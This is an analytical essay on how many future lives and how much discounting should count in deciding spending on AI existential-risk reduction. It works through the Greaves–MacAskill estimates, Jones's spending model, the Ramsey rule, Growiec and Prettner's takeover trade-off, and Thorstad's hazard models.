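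Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, rely less on space. They argue that effects more than about a century away are the most important feature of the most important choices we face today. They first estimate how long humanity might last. The past survival of *Homo sapiens* suggests at least another 87,000 years before natural causes end the species. Mammal species last between half a million and six million years on average. Humans are better equipped to survive disasters than other mammals, so Greaves and MacAskill also consider the interval between mass extinctions (30 million to 100 million years) and how long the Earth will stay habitable (about a billion years). For population, they cite a United Nations projection of around 11 billion people by 2100.

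They then take six scenarios from the researcher Toby Newberry, who estimated how long civilisation would last in each and how many lives it could support per century.

| Scenario | Duration, years | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, with the lifespan of a typical mammal species | 1 million | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, with digital minds | 1 million | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10 billion | 10^19 | 10^27 |
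| Solar System, with digital minds | 1 billion | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10 trillion | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10 trillion | 10^34 | 10^45 |

An expected-value calculation averages over all the scenarios, weighted by their probabilities, and the largest scenario usually determines the result. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the average. But if an analyst who expected ten billion people per century for a million years adds a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years, the average rises a hundredfold. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10^32 lives to the average.

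For this reason Greaves and MacAskill think that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10^24. They admit that a case resting on tiny probabilities of speculative scenarios would be unattractive, so they repeat their calculations with 10^18 and 10^14 (100 trillion). The lowest figure excludes space settlement and digital minds. A summary by the Global Priorities Institute, which published their paper, reaches the same 10^14 from a 0.1% chance that ten billion people per century live on Earth for the next billion years. Some dispute whether even this figure is too high, but it is large enough to greatly change how AI safety compares with other good causes.

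### Lives saved per $100

Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century, well below the 1% to 10% that they take from expert judgement. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The expected number of lives saved then follows in three steps:

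1. The billion dollars cuts the risk by 1% of 0.1%, which is 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000.
2. A billion dollars contains ten million sums of $100, so each $100 cuts the risk by 1 in a trillion.
3. With 10^14 future people, a cut of 1 in a trillion is worth 100 lives in expectation.

The benchmark is distributing mosquito nets against malaria, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. AI safety spending is calculated to save 4,000 times as many, or 100 lives per $100. That figure rises to a million lives if there will be 10^18 future people, and to a trillion if there will be 10^24.

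If only the eight billion people alive today count, the same $100 saves 0.008 lives, about a third as many as it would if spent on mosquito nets. Counting 10^14 future people as well makes AI safety spending thousands of times better than the best short-term charity, even though the programme and its effect on risk are the same. For the two to be equal, the AI safety spending would have to be 4,000 times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill assume, or 40 trillion times less effective with 10^24 future people.

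Their other examples show that a large future does not make every kind of risk reduction worthwhile. For pandemics, they use Millett and Snyder-Beattie's conservative estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1% of the extinction risk, which they put at 1 in 22,000 over the century. For asteroids, they rely partly on Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, which builds on Matheny's work.

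| Lives saved per $100 | 10^14 future people | 10^18 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Pandemic defence | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |

On the lowest estimate, pandemic defence falls slightly short of mosquito nets, and asteroid detection falls far short. Only the AI estimate passes in every column, and it has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how cost-effective AI safety work is. The figure of 1% of catastrophes prevented per billion dollars is their own judgement.

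It is also a judgement about the first billions of dollars spent in a neglected field. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill say they are not sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best long-term projects. A calculation of lives per $100 cannot answer that question, because it treats every $100 as equally productive. Answering it requires a model in which extra spending becomes less effective.

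### Future people in Jones's model

Jones's model has this feature. To include later generations, he gives a positive value to W_F, the term that he sets to zero in his main calculation and adds to the value V of a living person's remaining life:

W_F = N_F × V_F

N_F is the effective number of future people, as a multiple of the present population, and V_F is the value of each of their lives. The number is "effective" because future people can count at less than full weight. Eight billion at full weight and 80 billion at a tenth both give N_F = 1. Jones sets V_F at 2V, because V is the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life and a newborn has about twice as long to live. He considers this conservative, since people in a world that survived AI might be much richer and live much longer.

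Counting one future generation (N_F = 1) raises optimal spending at his baseline values from 15.8% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year to 29.5%. In his simulations with randomly drawn inputs, average spending rises from 8.1% to 18.4% of GDP, and the share of runs in which optimal spending is zero falls from 33.1% to 15.0%. Including this generation affects the average nearly as much as raising the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10%.

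An N_F of 1 is very small by the standards of the longtermist estimates. It stands for eight billion people, fewer than would live in a single century of Greaves and MacAskill's smallest scenario, which lasts 10,000 centuries. Jones goes no further, but his equation can be solved for larger values. At his baseline values it becomes

e^(6.93s) = 0.03465 × K × (1 − s)²

where s is the share of GDP spent each year for ten years. The number 0.03465 combines the effectiveness of spending (6.93) with the removable risk (0.5%). K is the value of everything that an extinction would destroy, in years of consumption per living person:

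K = 122 + 326 × N_F

The 122 is the value of a living person's remaining life, 180 years of consumption, after Jones's reductions for ageing and discounting. The 326 is twice 180, discounted in the same way but not reduced for ageing, since people who are not yet born lose no years by waiting. (Jones describes the N_F = 1 case as equivalent to tripling the value of life, but exact tripling would give about 27%. The formula for K used here reproduces both of his published results.)

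The table extends the series. Only the 15.8% and 29.5% figures are Jones's results; the others are calculated from his equation. The last column corrects the units by counting all ten years of cost, which divides the right-hand side of the equation by ten.

| N_F | Future people's share of the benefit | Best spending, % of GDP, Jones's equation | Best spending, % of GDP, ten years of cost counted |
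|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 29.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 96% | 49 | 27 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 68 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 99.96% | 83 | 68 |
| 12,500 (100 trillion people) | over 99.99% | 93 | 84 |
| 1 million | over 99.99% | 99 | 97 |

### Dominating the benefits and dominating the budget

The far-future term supplies nearly three-quarters of the benefit at N_F = 1 and nearly all of it at N_F = 10. Between N_F = 1 and N_F = 1,000, the value of preventing extinction grows more than 700-fold, but spending less than triples under Jones's equation.

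Diminishing returns account for part of this. At Jones's baseline values, each additional 10% of GDP spent annually for ten years halves the remaining removable risk. The first 10% cuts the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points, the second by 0.125, and the tenth by only about 0.0005. Each further cut to consumption also reduces wellbeing by more, because the wellbeing from an extra dollar in the model is proportional to 1/c², where c is consumption. Someone who has given up half their income loses four times as much wellbeing from giving up another dollar as someone who has given up nothing, and someone who has given up 90% loses a hundred times as much.

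Whether the far-future term determines the decision depends on what the analyst is deciding. If a government must accept or reject a programme with a fixed cost and a known effect on the risk, a term that dominates the benefits also determines the decision. If the government is choosing how much to spend, diminishing returns still limit the budget, even if the term makes up nearly all of the benefit.

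Those limits no longer hold when the number of future people is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, 100 trillion people, gives an N_F of about 12,500, and the best policy under Jones's equation is then to spend 93% of GDP for ten years. Their main estimate of 10^24 would leave each American about seven cents a year to live on. Raising N_F from 1,000 to a million cuts consumption from about 17% of income to less than 1%, and the extra spending lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.001 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley object to such extreme burdens.

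The model's most extreme figures are unreliable because it has no minimum income below which people starve and assumes that output stays the same however little people consume. Someone who cared only about the far future would still want present people fed, housed and able to do research, so their ideal budget would be well below 99%. But it would leave present people only what they needed to keep civilisation going, which is still an enormous sacrifice.

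The results for large N_F also depend on Jones's assumption that more money always buys some further reduction in risk. But worthwhile safety projects might run out. If the world could remove all of the removable risk for 2% of GDP, it should spend no more than that, whether the future held a billion people or 10^45. Nobody knows whether projects would run out, or at what budget. There would probably always be some proposal with a tiny chance of helping, and with 10^24 people at stake, that chance would be enough to justify funding it.

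### Inputs that still matter

Once the far-future term dominates, the value of living people's own safety barely affects optimal spending. At N_F = 1,000, doubling that value alone, or leaving it out, changes optimal spending by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The size of the risk, the share of it that spending can remove and the effectiveness of the spending still matter, but their effects change. The first column below repeats Jones's results with no future people, and the second applies his equation to N_F = 1,000.

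| Change from the baseline | Best spending, N_F = 0 | Best spending, N_F = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 83% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 79% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 78% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 95% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 54% |

Halving the risk nearly halves the budget when only living people count, but lowers it by only four percentage points when N_F is 1,000. A less effective safety technology also lowers the budget when only living people count, because they do better to keep their money if spending achieves little. With a vast future at stake, a less effective technology raises the budget, because much of the removable risk remains and it is worth paying more to reduce it. A highly effective technology lowers the budget in this case because it soon leaves little risk to remove.

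The best budget is still zero if spending achieves nothing, but spending now has to achieve very little to be worthwhile. With no future people, the best budget in Jones's equation is zero if spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15% of the removable risk. At N_F = 1,000, that threshold is about 0.006%. Very few people who think AI safety research has any value could be confident that it falls below that. A more serious possibility is that some spending raises the risk, for example by speeding up the development of dangerous systems, and a larger future makes such spending worse.

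The effectiveness estimates also determine which safety projects rank highest, because the number of future people multiplies the value of every extinction-preventing project by the same factor. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety saves 5,000 times as many lives as $100 spent on pandemic defence, whether they assume 10^14 future people or 10^24. That ratio depends heavily on their unsupported judgement that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes. If the true share were 5,000 times smaller, both kinds of spending would save the same number of lives per dollar.

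## Does discounting stop the far future from dominating?

Discounting gives a benefit less weight the later it arrives, and economists do it in almost every cost-benefit analysis. The effect compounds, so at 2% a year a benefit 1,000 years from now counts for about one 400-millionth as much as it would today. This greatly shrinks most estimates of the far-future term. But some of the reasons for discounting apply only to money, and an analyst who uses the same rate for lives needs a different justification.

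### The Ramsey rule

The standard formula is named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. It starts from the value today of one extra dollar of consumption in year t:

e^(−ρt) × u′(c_t)

As in Leigh's formula, ρ is the rate at which later wellbeing loses weight only because it is later, which economists call pure time preference. The second factor, u′(c_t), is the wellbeing that an extra dollar brings to people who consume c_t. Economists usually assume that u′(c) = c^(−θ), where θ measures how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. If consumption grows at a rate g, then u′(c_t) falls at the rate θg, and the value of the extra dollar falls at

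r = ρ + θg

If growth is 2% a year, people a century from now will be 7.4 times richer than we are. With θ = 1, an extra dollar will bring them 1/7.4 as much wellbeing as it brings us, which is a good reason to discount their money even if ρ is zero.

It is not a reason to discount their existence. A rich person gains little from another dollar but loses at least as much as a poor person by not being alive. The formula confirms this. The most that people in year t would pay for a year of life is roughly u(c_t)/u′(c_t), which rises as they get richer. To convert this into today's money, the analyst multiplies it by e^(−ρt) × u′(c_t)/u′(c_0). The two u′(c_t) terms cancel, leaving

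e^(−ρt) × u(c_t)/u′(c_0)

Only pure time preference now reduces the value of the later life, so an analyst who discounts at the full rate r while keeping the value of a statistical life (VSL) at its present level is making a mistake. The error is small over a decade, but with θg at 2%, the analyst undervalues lives 500 years away by a factor of about 22,000.

### How much of the future is left

If humanity enjoys the same welfare every year forever, the discounted total equals 1/ρ years of welfare, where ρ is the annual rate at which welfare is discounted. An endless future is therefore worth 50 years of welfare at a rate of 2%, and 1,000 years at 0.1%.

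The table applies this to Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, in which ten billion people are born every century for a million years. The last column shows the best budget from Jones's equation when it includes the discounted number of people and all ten years of cost. With the same costs but no future people, the best budget was zero.

| Rate of pure time preference | Years' worth of welfare | Share of the weight more than a century away | Future people, discounted | Best spending, % of GDP |
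|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 14% | 5 billion | 1 |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 10 billion | 7 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 61% | 20 billion | 13 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 100 billion | 29 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 99% | 1 trillion | 51 |
| 0 | 1 million | 99.99% | 100 trillion | 84 |

At a discount rate of 2% a year, the far future no longer dominates. Future people count for less in total than the eight billion alive today, and half of their weight belongs to people born in the next 35 years. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $100 spent on AI safety then counts as saving 0.013 lives, about half as many as $100 spent on mosquito nets. AI safety does better than the nets only if the rate is below about 0.6%.

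Space settlement complicates this less than one might expect. Nothing travels faster than light, so settlers spreading in all directions can fill at most a sphere whose radius grows by one light year a year. Its volume grows with t³, and exponential discounting eventually outruns any power of t:

∫ t³ e^(−ρt) dt = 6/ρ⁴

Any constant positive rate therefore makes the total finite, though it can still be large. There are about four stars per 1,000 cubic light years near the Sun. If settlers set out today at the speed of light, and every star they reached immediately supported as much welfare as the Earth does now, the discounted total at 2% would be about 630,000 years of the Earth's present welfare. If they set out in 500 years, it would be only 29 years' worth, less than the 50 years' worth from the Earth itself. Discounting at 2% therefore limits even very optimistic scenarios, provided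 that they begin some centuries from now. At 0.1%, a 500-year delay would remove only 40% of the total.

### The rates that governments use

American agencies take their discount rates from Circular A-4, guidance issued by the White House budget office. The 2003 version prescribes 7%, based on the return on private investment, and 3%, based on how people trade present for later consumption. A revision in November 2023 replaced both with 2%. The draft had proposed 1.7%, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

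In January 2025 the White House ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version. *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, an advocacy group that monitors federal websites, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency instructed its staff that autumn to use discount rates of 7% and 3% in a tool for valuing cleaner air. EDGI claims that economists and philosophers widely support the 2% rate. But *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) concludes that most of the nine experts who reviewed the 2023 proposals thought the changes to discounting ill-advised.

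The British rate follows the Ramsey rule more openly. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, published in June 2026, sets out the current formula, which adds an allowance L for catastrophic risk:

r = ρ + θg + L = 0.5% + (1 × 2%) + 1% = 3.5%

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates of θ between 1 and 1.5 and uses 1. Using 1.5 would raise the discount rate to 4.5%. The choice of θ should not affect the weight given to future lives. Without the growth term, the British rate is 1.5%, which recent editions of the Green Book have used for health.

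A rate of 1.5% makes an endless future worth 67 years of present welfare. For very long projects, officials also test the result with ρ set to zero, which leaves only L, the 1% for catastrophe, and raises the total to 100 years. So in British appraisals, L reduces the weight of future welfare more than pure time preference does. L covers any event that would wipe out a project's returns or change them unpredictably. This is much broader than extinction, but a constant extinction hazard would enter the formula in the same way. HM Treasury asked its reviewers whether L still accounts correctly for such risks.

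### Declining rates

British officials use lower discount rates for effects more than 30 years away. The schedule they adopted in 2003 starts at 3.5% and falls in steps, to 3% after year 30 and eventually to 1% after year 300.

Uncertainty about the right discount rate is one reason to use a rate that declines over time. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The expected value of a future benefit is the average of its values at those two rates, which is higher than its value at the average rate of 3%. The single rate that gives the same answer is 2.8% after ten years, 1.7% after 100 years, and 1.1% after 500 years, because by then the 5% case adds almost nothing to the average. Over longer periods, the effective rate gets closer to the lowest rate that might be right.

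Under the British schedule of declining discount rates, a benefit 500 years away counts more than 5,000 times as much as it would at a constant 3.5%. Yet the schedule raises the value of a constant annual benefit that lasts forever only from 29 times the annual amount to 32 times, because distant benefits have already been heavily discounted by the time the rates get low.

Applied to pure time preference, the reasoning behind declining rates can give the far future more weight than the official schedule does. An analyst might be 99% confident that pure time preference should be 2% but give a 1% chance to the view that it should be zero. Averaging as before then gives every future person at least 1% of full weight, however late they are born. Greaves and MacAskill's 100 trillion people would count as a trillion, as many as at a constant rate of 0.01%. Some philosophers reject averaging across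 moral views because uncertainty about ethics may differ from uncertainty about interest rates. But anyone who accepts it must be nearly certain that pure time preference should be above zero for discounting to keep the far future from dominating.

### Is pure time preference defensible?

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen compare distance in time with distance in space in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They argue that an injury matters no less when the victim is farther from the person who caused it, and they see no reason to treat years differently. Later benefits may be less certain or may go to richer people, but an analyst can adjust for each of these directly, and neither changes by a fixed percentage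 every year.

Leigh points out in the Australian Treasury lecture that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, Christopher Columbus's life would be worth more than the lives of all eight billion people alive today, and one life today would be worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now. Leigh notes that economists commonly use rates of 3% to 5% and accepts those rates for income. The example is a decisive objection to discounting lives at those rates, but a weaker one to pure time preference alone, for which officials use much lower rates. One life comes to outweigh eight billion after about 470 years at 5%, but only after about 4,600 years at the British rate of 0.5%. A defender of the lower rate still has to accept the same comparison over that longer period.

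One reply is that people prefer to have good things sooner, market interest rates reflect this preference, and a democratic government should respect its citizens' preferences. But market rates also reflect expected growth and risk. And they show how people trade their own consumption now against their own consumption later, which is little evidence of how they would weigh their lives against other people's. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, list short-sightedness and fear of one's own death among the possible sources of impatience, and neither makes a stranger's life in the year 2500 less important.

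Interest rates can also matter because a government that can earn 5% on an investment may do better to invest now and compensate later generations than to prevent some small harm to them. That argument is sensible for roads or flood defences, but no fund can compensate people who never exist because of extinction.

Special obligations offer a better defence of discounting. Parents owe more to their children than to strangers, and a government owes more to its citizens than to people in the distant future. If concern halves with each generation of 25 years, it falls at about 2.8% a year. But most people's concern for strangers does not keep halving. They care less about a foreigner than about a cousin, but not a billion times less. If concern levels off at 1% of full strength, 100 trillion future people still count as much as a trillion people would at full strength.

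The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that any ranking of infinite streams of wellbeing that meets a few plausible conditions must favour earlier wellbeing. Without discounting, one unit of welfare every year for ever adds up to infinity, and so do two units a year, so the sums cannot rank the second future above the first. But the result requires only that the discount rate be positive. A rate of one billionth a year would meet that requirement and still leave a billion years' worth of future welfare. The result also doesn't apply if humanity will certainly end at some date.

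A more practical objection is that having no pure time preference would require too much sacrifice. In a simple growth model where capital always earns the same return, a society with no pure time preference should save 1/θ of its income. At θ = 1.5 that is two-thirds, far more than people do save, and the economist Kenneth Arrow thought that the living could not be morally required to give up so much. Parfit and Cowen answer that if the sacrifice is too great, we should limit it. A cap on what each generation must give up would do this without implying that later people matter less. This answer seems right, and it would also apply to the budgets above 80% of GDP in Jones's equation.

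### Trading survival for growth

Discounting also affects how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. Growiec and Prettner published their model in 2025 and revised it in April 2026. It compares two worlds. In the first, people stay in charge, consumption grows by 1.75% a year, and AI poses no existential risk. In the second, AI systems that outperform people at every economically valuable task take over the main decisions. Growth then rises to somewhere between 5% and 40%, but the systems may kill everyone at once. A planner who cares about the welfare of a typical person should accept a probability p of immediate extinction only if

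(1 − p) × W_AI ≥ W_0

where W_AI is the discounted welfare in the AI world if all goes well and W_0 is the welfare in the world without a takeover. The table gives the highest acceptable p when AI raises growth to 30%.

| Curvature of utility | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| θ = 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| θ = 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

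The curvature of the utility function, θ, matters far more than the discount rate. When θ is 1 or less, wellbeing rises without limit as people get richer, so enough growth can make up for a large risk of death. When θ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that people approach with or without AI, so AI only brings them close to it sooner.

That also explains why the effect of patience depends on θ. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient society would accept more immediate risk, but their results support this only when θ is 1 or less, where a patient planner values the ever-growing gains in later centuries. With θ at 1.5 or 2, a lower discount rate generally makes the planner more cautious, because extinction is a permanent loss while reaching the ceiling early brings only a temporary benefit.

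The figures for θ above 1 are also tiny partly because of how the model measures consumption. The results imply that the model sets today's consumption at roughly 47,000 times the minimum needed to stay alive, as if a person could survive on about a dollar a year. At θ = 1.5, people would then already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that any amount of money could bring, so growth could add almost nothing. If the minimum were instead a hundredth of today's consumption, or about $470 a year, the acceptable risk at a 3% discount rate would rise from 0.28% to about 6%. (Growiec and Prettner do not report this calculation, which is based on their published figures.) The model supports caution about AI more reliably than it supports any particular threshold for acceptable risk.

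At a discount rate of zero, Growiec and Prettner regard the choice as obvious if extinction is certain to come eventually. A future that never ends has infinite value and one that ends has finite value, so no amount of growth could compensate for extinction. This comparison doesn't settle the case where extinction is only a risk, because a 90% chance of infinite value is also infinite. The planner can instead add up welfare to a distant date and then move that date further away. With θ above 1, the gain from faster growth stops increasing while the expected loss from extinction grows with every year added, so any risk above zero eventually becomes unacceptable. With θ = 1, the gains from growth also keep increasing, and the acceptable risk approaches 94%. An undiscounted future therefore rules out any gamble on survival only if there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life.

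Discounting makes much less difference to spending when the danger is near. With θ = 1, growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up 92% of consumption every year to avoid certain extinction a century after the takeover. At a discount rate of 5%, the planner would give up only 27%. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87% at the lower rate and 81% at the higher.

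### Whose lives count

Discounting can stop the far future from dominating, but the result depends on small differences in a rate that nobody can measure. On Greaves and MacAskill's lowest population estimate, spending on AI safety is less cost-effective than spending on mosquito nets at a discount rate of 0.6% a year, but more cost-effective at 0.5%, the British rate of pure time preference. No fact about AI or the people affected favours one rate over the other. An analyst who picks one is choosing how much later people count, and a government that wants to favour its living citizens could say so openly.

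Pure time preference also gives too little weight to people who will certainly exist. Suppose that leaking nuclear waste will kill a million such people in 1,000 years. At 2% a year, their deaths together count as 0.0025 of a death today, so with a VSL of $10 million a government should spend no more than $25,000 to save them. Most people who refuse to sacrifice the present for trillions of possible lives would still find that limit appalling. They probably object to counting people who may never exist, to relying on tiny probabilities or to the size of the sacrifice, and a discount rate addresses none of these objections.

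## How large is the future that risk reduction can be expected to save?

Someone who rejects pure time preference and counts every future person fully must still estimate how many people a reduction in risk would save. If humanity survives advanced AI but dies out a century later from something else, spending on AI safety will have added only one century. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of 100 trillion future people assumes that humanity lasts another 10,000 centuries. If the extinction hazard (the probability per century that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far) is constant, it must be about 0.01% for humanity's expected survival to be that long. Ord's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 is much higher, at one in six.

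### When every century is equally dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, works out what follows if the hazard never falls. In his simplest model, every century of human existence is worth v, every century carries the same risk r, and any catastrophe means extinction. The expected value of the future is the value of each century multiplied by the chance of surviving it:

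V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

Suppose that a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks alone. The gain follows in three steps:

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. If humanity survives, it gets this century and the expected value of all later ones. That is v + v(1 − r)/r, which equals v/r.
3. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, or f × v.

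The benefit of halving this century's risk is the same however high the risk is. Cutting it from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human existence, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only one century. When the risk is higher, a policy has more of it to remove but protects a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

A higher hazard reduces the gain from a cut of a fixed number of percentage points. A cut of 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.001 × v/r. The table sets v at ten billion lives, and its last column applies Jones's equation, including all ten years of cost.

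| Risk in every later century | Expected future, centuries | Future people | Lives saved by a 0.1 pp cut now | Best spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 50 billion | 50 million | 22 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 51 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 trillion | 10 billion | 70 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 trillion | 100 billion | 84 |

A constant 20% risk of extinction per century makes Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the expected number of future people 2,000 times smaller. On their figures for AI safety, spending $100 would then save about 0.05 lives in expectation instead of 100, which is still twice as many as the same money would save if spent on mosquito nets. Future people would still outnumber the living by six to one, but about half of them would live within the next three centuries. The risk removes most of the expected people in the distant future but has much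 less effect on the number in the next few generations.

Lasting protection helps less than one might expect. Thorstad shows that if a policy cuts the risk in every century by a fraction f, the gain is v/r × f/(1 − f). At a 20% risk per century, a permanent cut of one tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent cut of nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. Eliminating the risk permanently would have infinite value in this model, but he knows of no proposal that could do so.

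### The hazard as a discount rate

The factor (1 − r) shrinks the value of later centuries as a discount rate does. A hazard of 20% a century equals about 0.22% a year, and 1% a century equals about 0.01% a year. Both are below the British rate of pure time preference, 0.5%. Thorstad suggests that some opponents of longtermism could rely on this kind of discounting alone. It is easier to defend than pure time preference because it does not treat later people as less important. In the example of nuclear waste that will kill a million people in 1,000 years, a hazard of 20% a century leaves an 11% chance that anyone will be alive to be harmed. The expected toll is about 110,000 deaths, whereas pure time preference of 2% reduced it to a small fraction of one death.

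Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, separate the risk of extinction from the ordinary risk of dying. Let M be the yearly probability that humanity ends, m the yearly probability that a given person dies, and b the birth rate. A selfish person multiplies the value of consumption by (1 − M)(1 − m) for each year of delay. Someone who cares equally about all descendants multiplies it by

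(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b) = (1 − M)(1 + n)

where n is the growth rate of the population. When the population is stable, this factor is simply 1 − M. Births make up for ordinary deaths, but nothing makes up for extinction.

The total value of the future is finite only if (1 − M)(1 + n) is less than 1, meaning that the hazard outweighs population growth. If the population grew by 1% a year forever, M would have to exceed about 0.99% a year. If the population shrank, the total would be finite even with zero hazard.

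The paradox in Growiec and Prettner's title is that people who come to believe in a higher M have less reason to invest for the future, including in preventing extinction. A project that pays off in 50 years keeps 95% of its value if the hazard is 0.1% a year, but only 61% if it is 1%. They offer this as one explanation of why societies spend so little on catastrophic risks. The one exception they allow is an intervention that people believe would lower the hazard itself.

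That exception covers nearly everything an AI safety budget would pay for. With a stable population, a constant annual hazard M and no other discounting, the future is worth about 1/M years of present welfare. Cutting this year's hazard by a fraction f gains f years regardless of M, as Thorstad found. Halving the hazard permanently gains 1,000 years if M is 0.1% but only 100 years if M is 1%, so the paradox holds in this case.

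But the paradox disappears once the analyst adds a modest rate of pure time preference. At the British rate of 0.5%, permanently halving the hazard gains about 15 years of present welfare if M is 0.1% and 33 years if M is 1%. Cutting the hazard by a tenth for one year is four times as valuable at the higher M. (Growiec and Prettner leave out other discounting and do not report these figures.) For a government that already discounts, a higher estimate of extinction risk therefore strengthens the case for measures that reduce the risk soon. The paradox remains a good argument against measures that would take many decades to work.

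### If the danger is temporary

Reducing today's risk is worth far more if the present danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a species has acquired the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through the present century and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century, the future after that is worth v/0.0001, or 10,000 centuries. A cut of 0.1 pp in today's risk then gains ten centuries, compared with six months under a constant 20% risk.

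The safe period must begin soon, because humanity has to survive every dangerous century before it. Thorstad calculates the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the perilous period.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
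| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The figures are in centuries of present value. If the perils last 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive them, so the safety that would follow adds almost no expected value. Thorstad compares this with a person who faces a 20% risk of death each day. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on surviving if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they would do better to enjoy the time left.

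Growth in the value of each century can also raise the total. If value rises with the square of time, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth 4.5 centuries. This increases to 60.5 centuries if value rises with the cube of time, as it might during steady expansion into space. With cubic growth and a 2% risk, removing a tenth of the risk is worth about 73,500 centuries. Moderate risk therefore limits the far-future term only if humanity stays on Earth or expands slowly. Thorstad doubts that people would keep expanding in every direction for so long, and notes that a late start would reduce the gain. But at a 2% risk, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving the next thousand years, so a delay of that length would not reduce the gain much.

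### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

The risk would have to fall 2,000-fold to get from the pessimists' 20% a century to 0.01%. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, and Ord lists virtues such as patience and unity that civilisation as a whole might acquire. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would lower the risk so much. A single world government would make decision-makers consider everyone instead of one nation, but this would increase their concern only about 25-fold in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people, and less than sevenfold in India and China, which each have more than 15%.

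Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A hostile AI system capable of taking over the Earth could probably also reach a colony on Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but they won't exist for millennia.

Economic growth offers a more developed argument. In the original version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2020, workers produce either consumer goods or safety. The hazard rises with total consumption C and falls with total safety output H:

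hazard = constant × C^ε × H^(−β)

As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their wellbeing, and they have more to lose by dying. A society that allocates its resources well will therefore move workers from consumption to safety. The hazard rises at first and then falls towards zero, which Aschenbrenner calls an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. Under some conditions humanity then has a good chance of lasting for billions of years. But if the hazard grows too fast with the size of the economy, and research becomes less productive too quickly, catastrophe is certain to come eventually.

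Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Stagnation is risky if dangerous technology already exists, and growth speeds up the invention of remedies and makes people more willing to pay for safety. Their 2024 version adds that faster progress leaves less time at each level of technology. If a dangerous level carries a risk of 0.5% a year, getting through it in ten years instead of 20 cuts the total risk from about 10% to about 5%.

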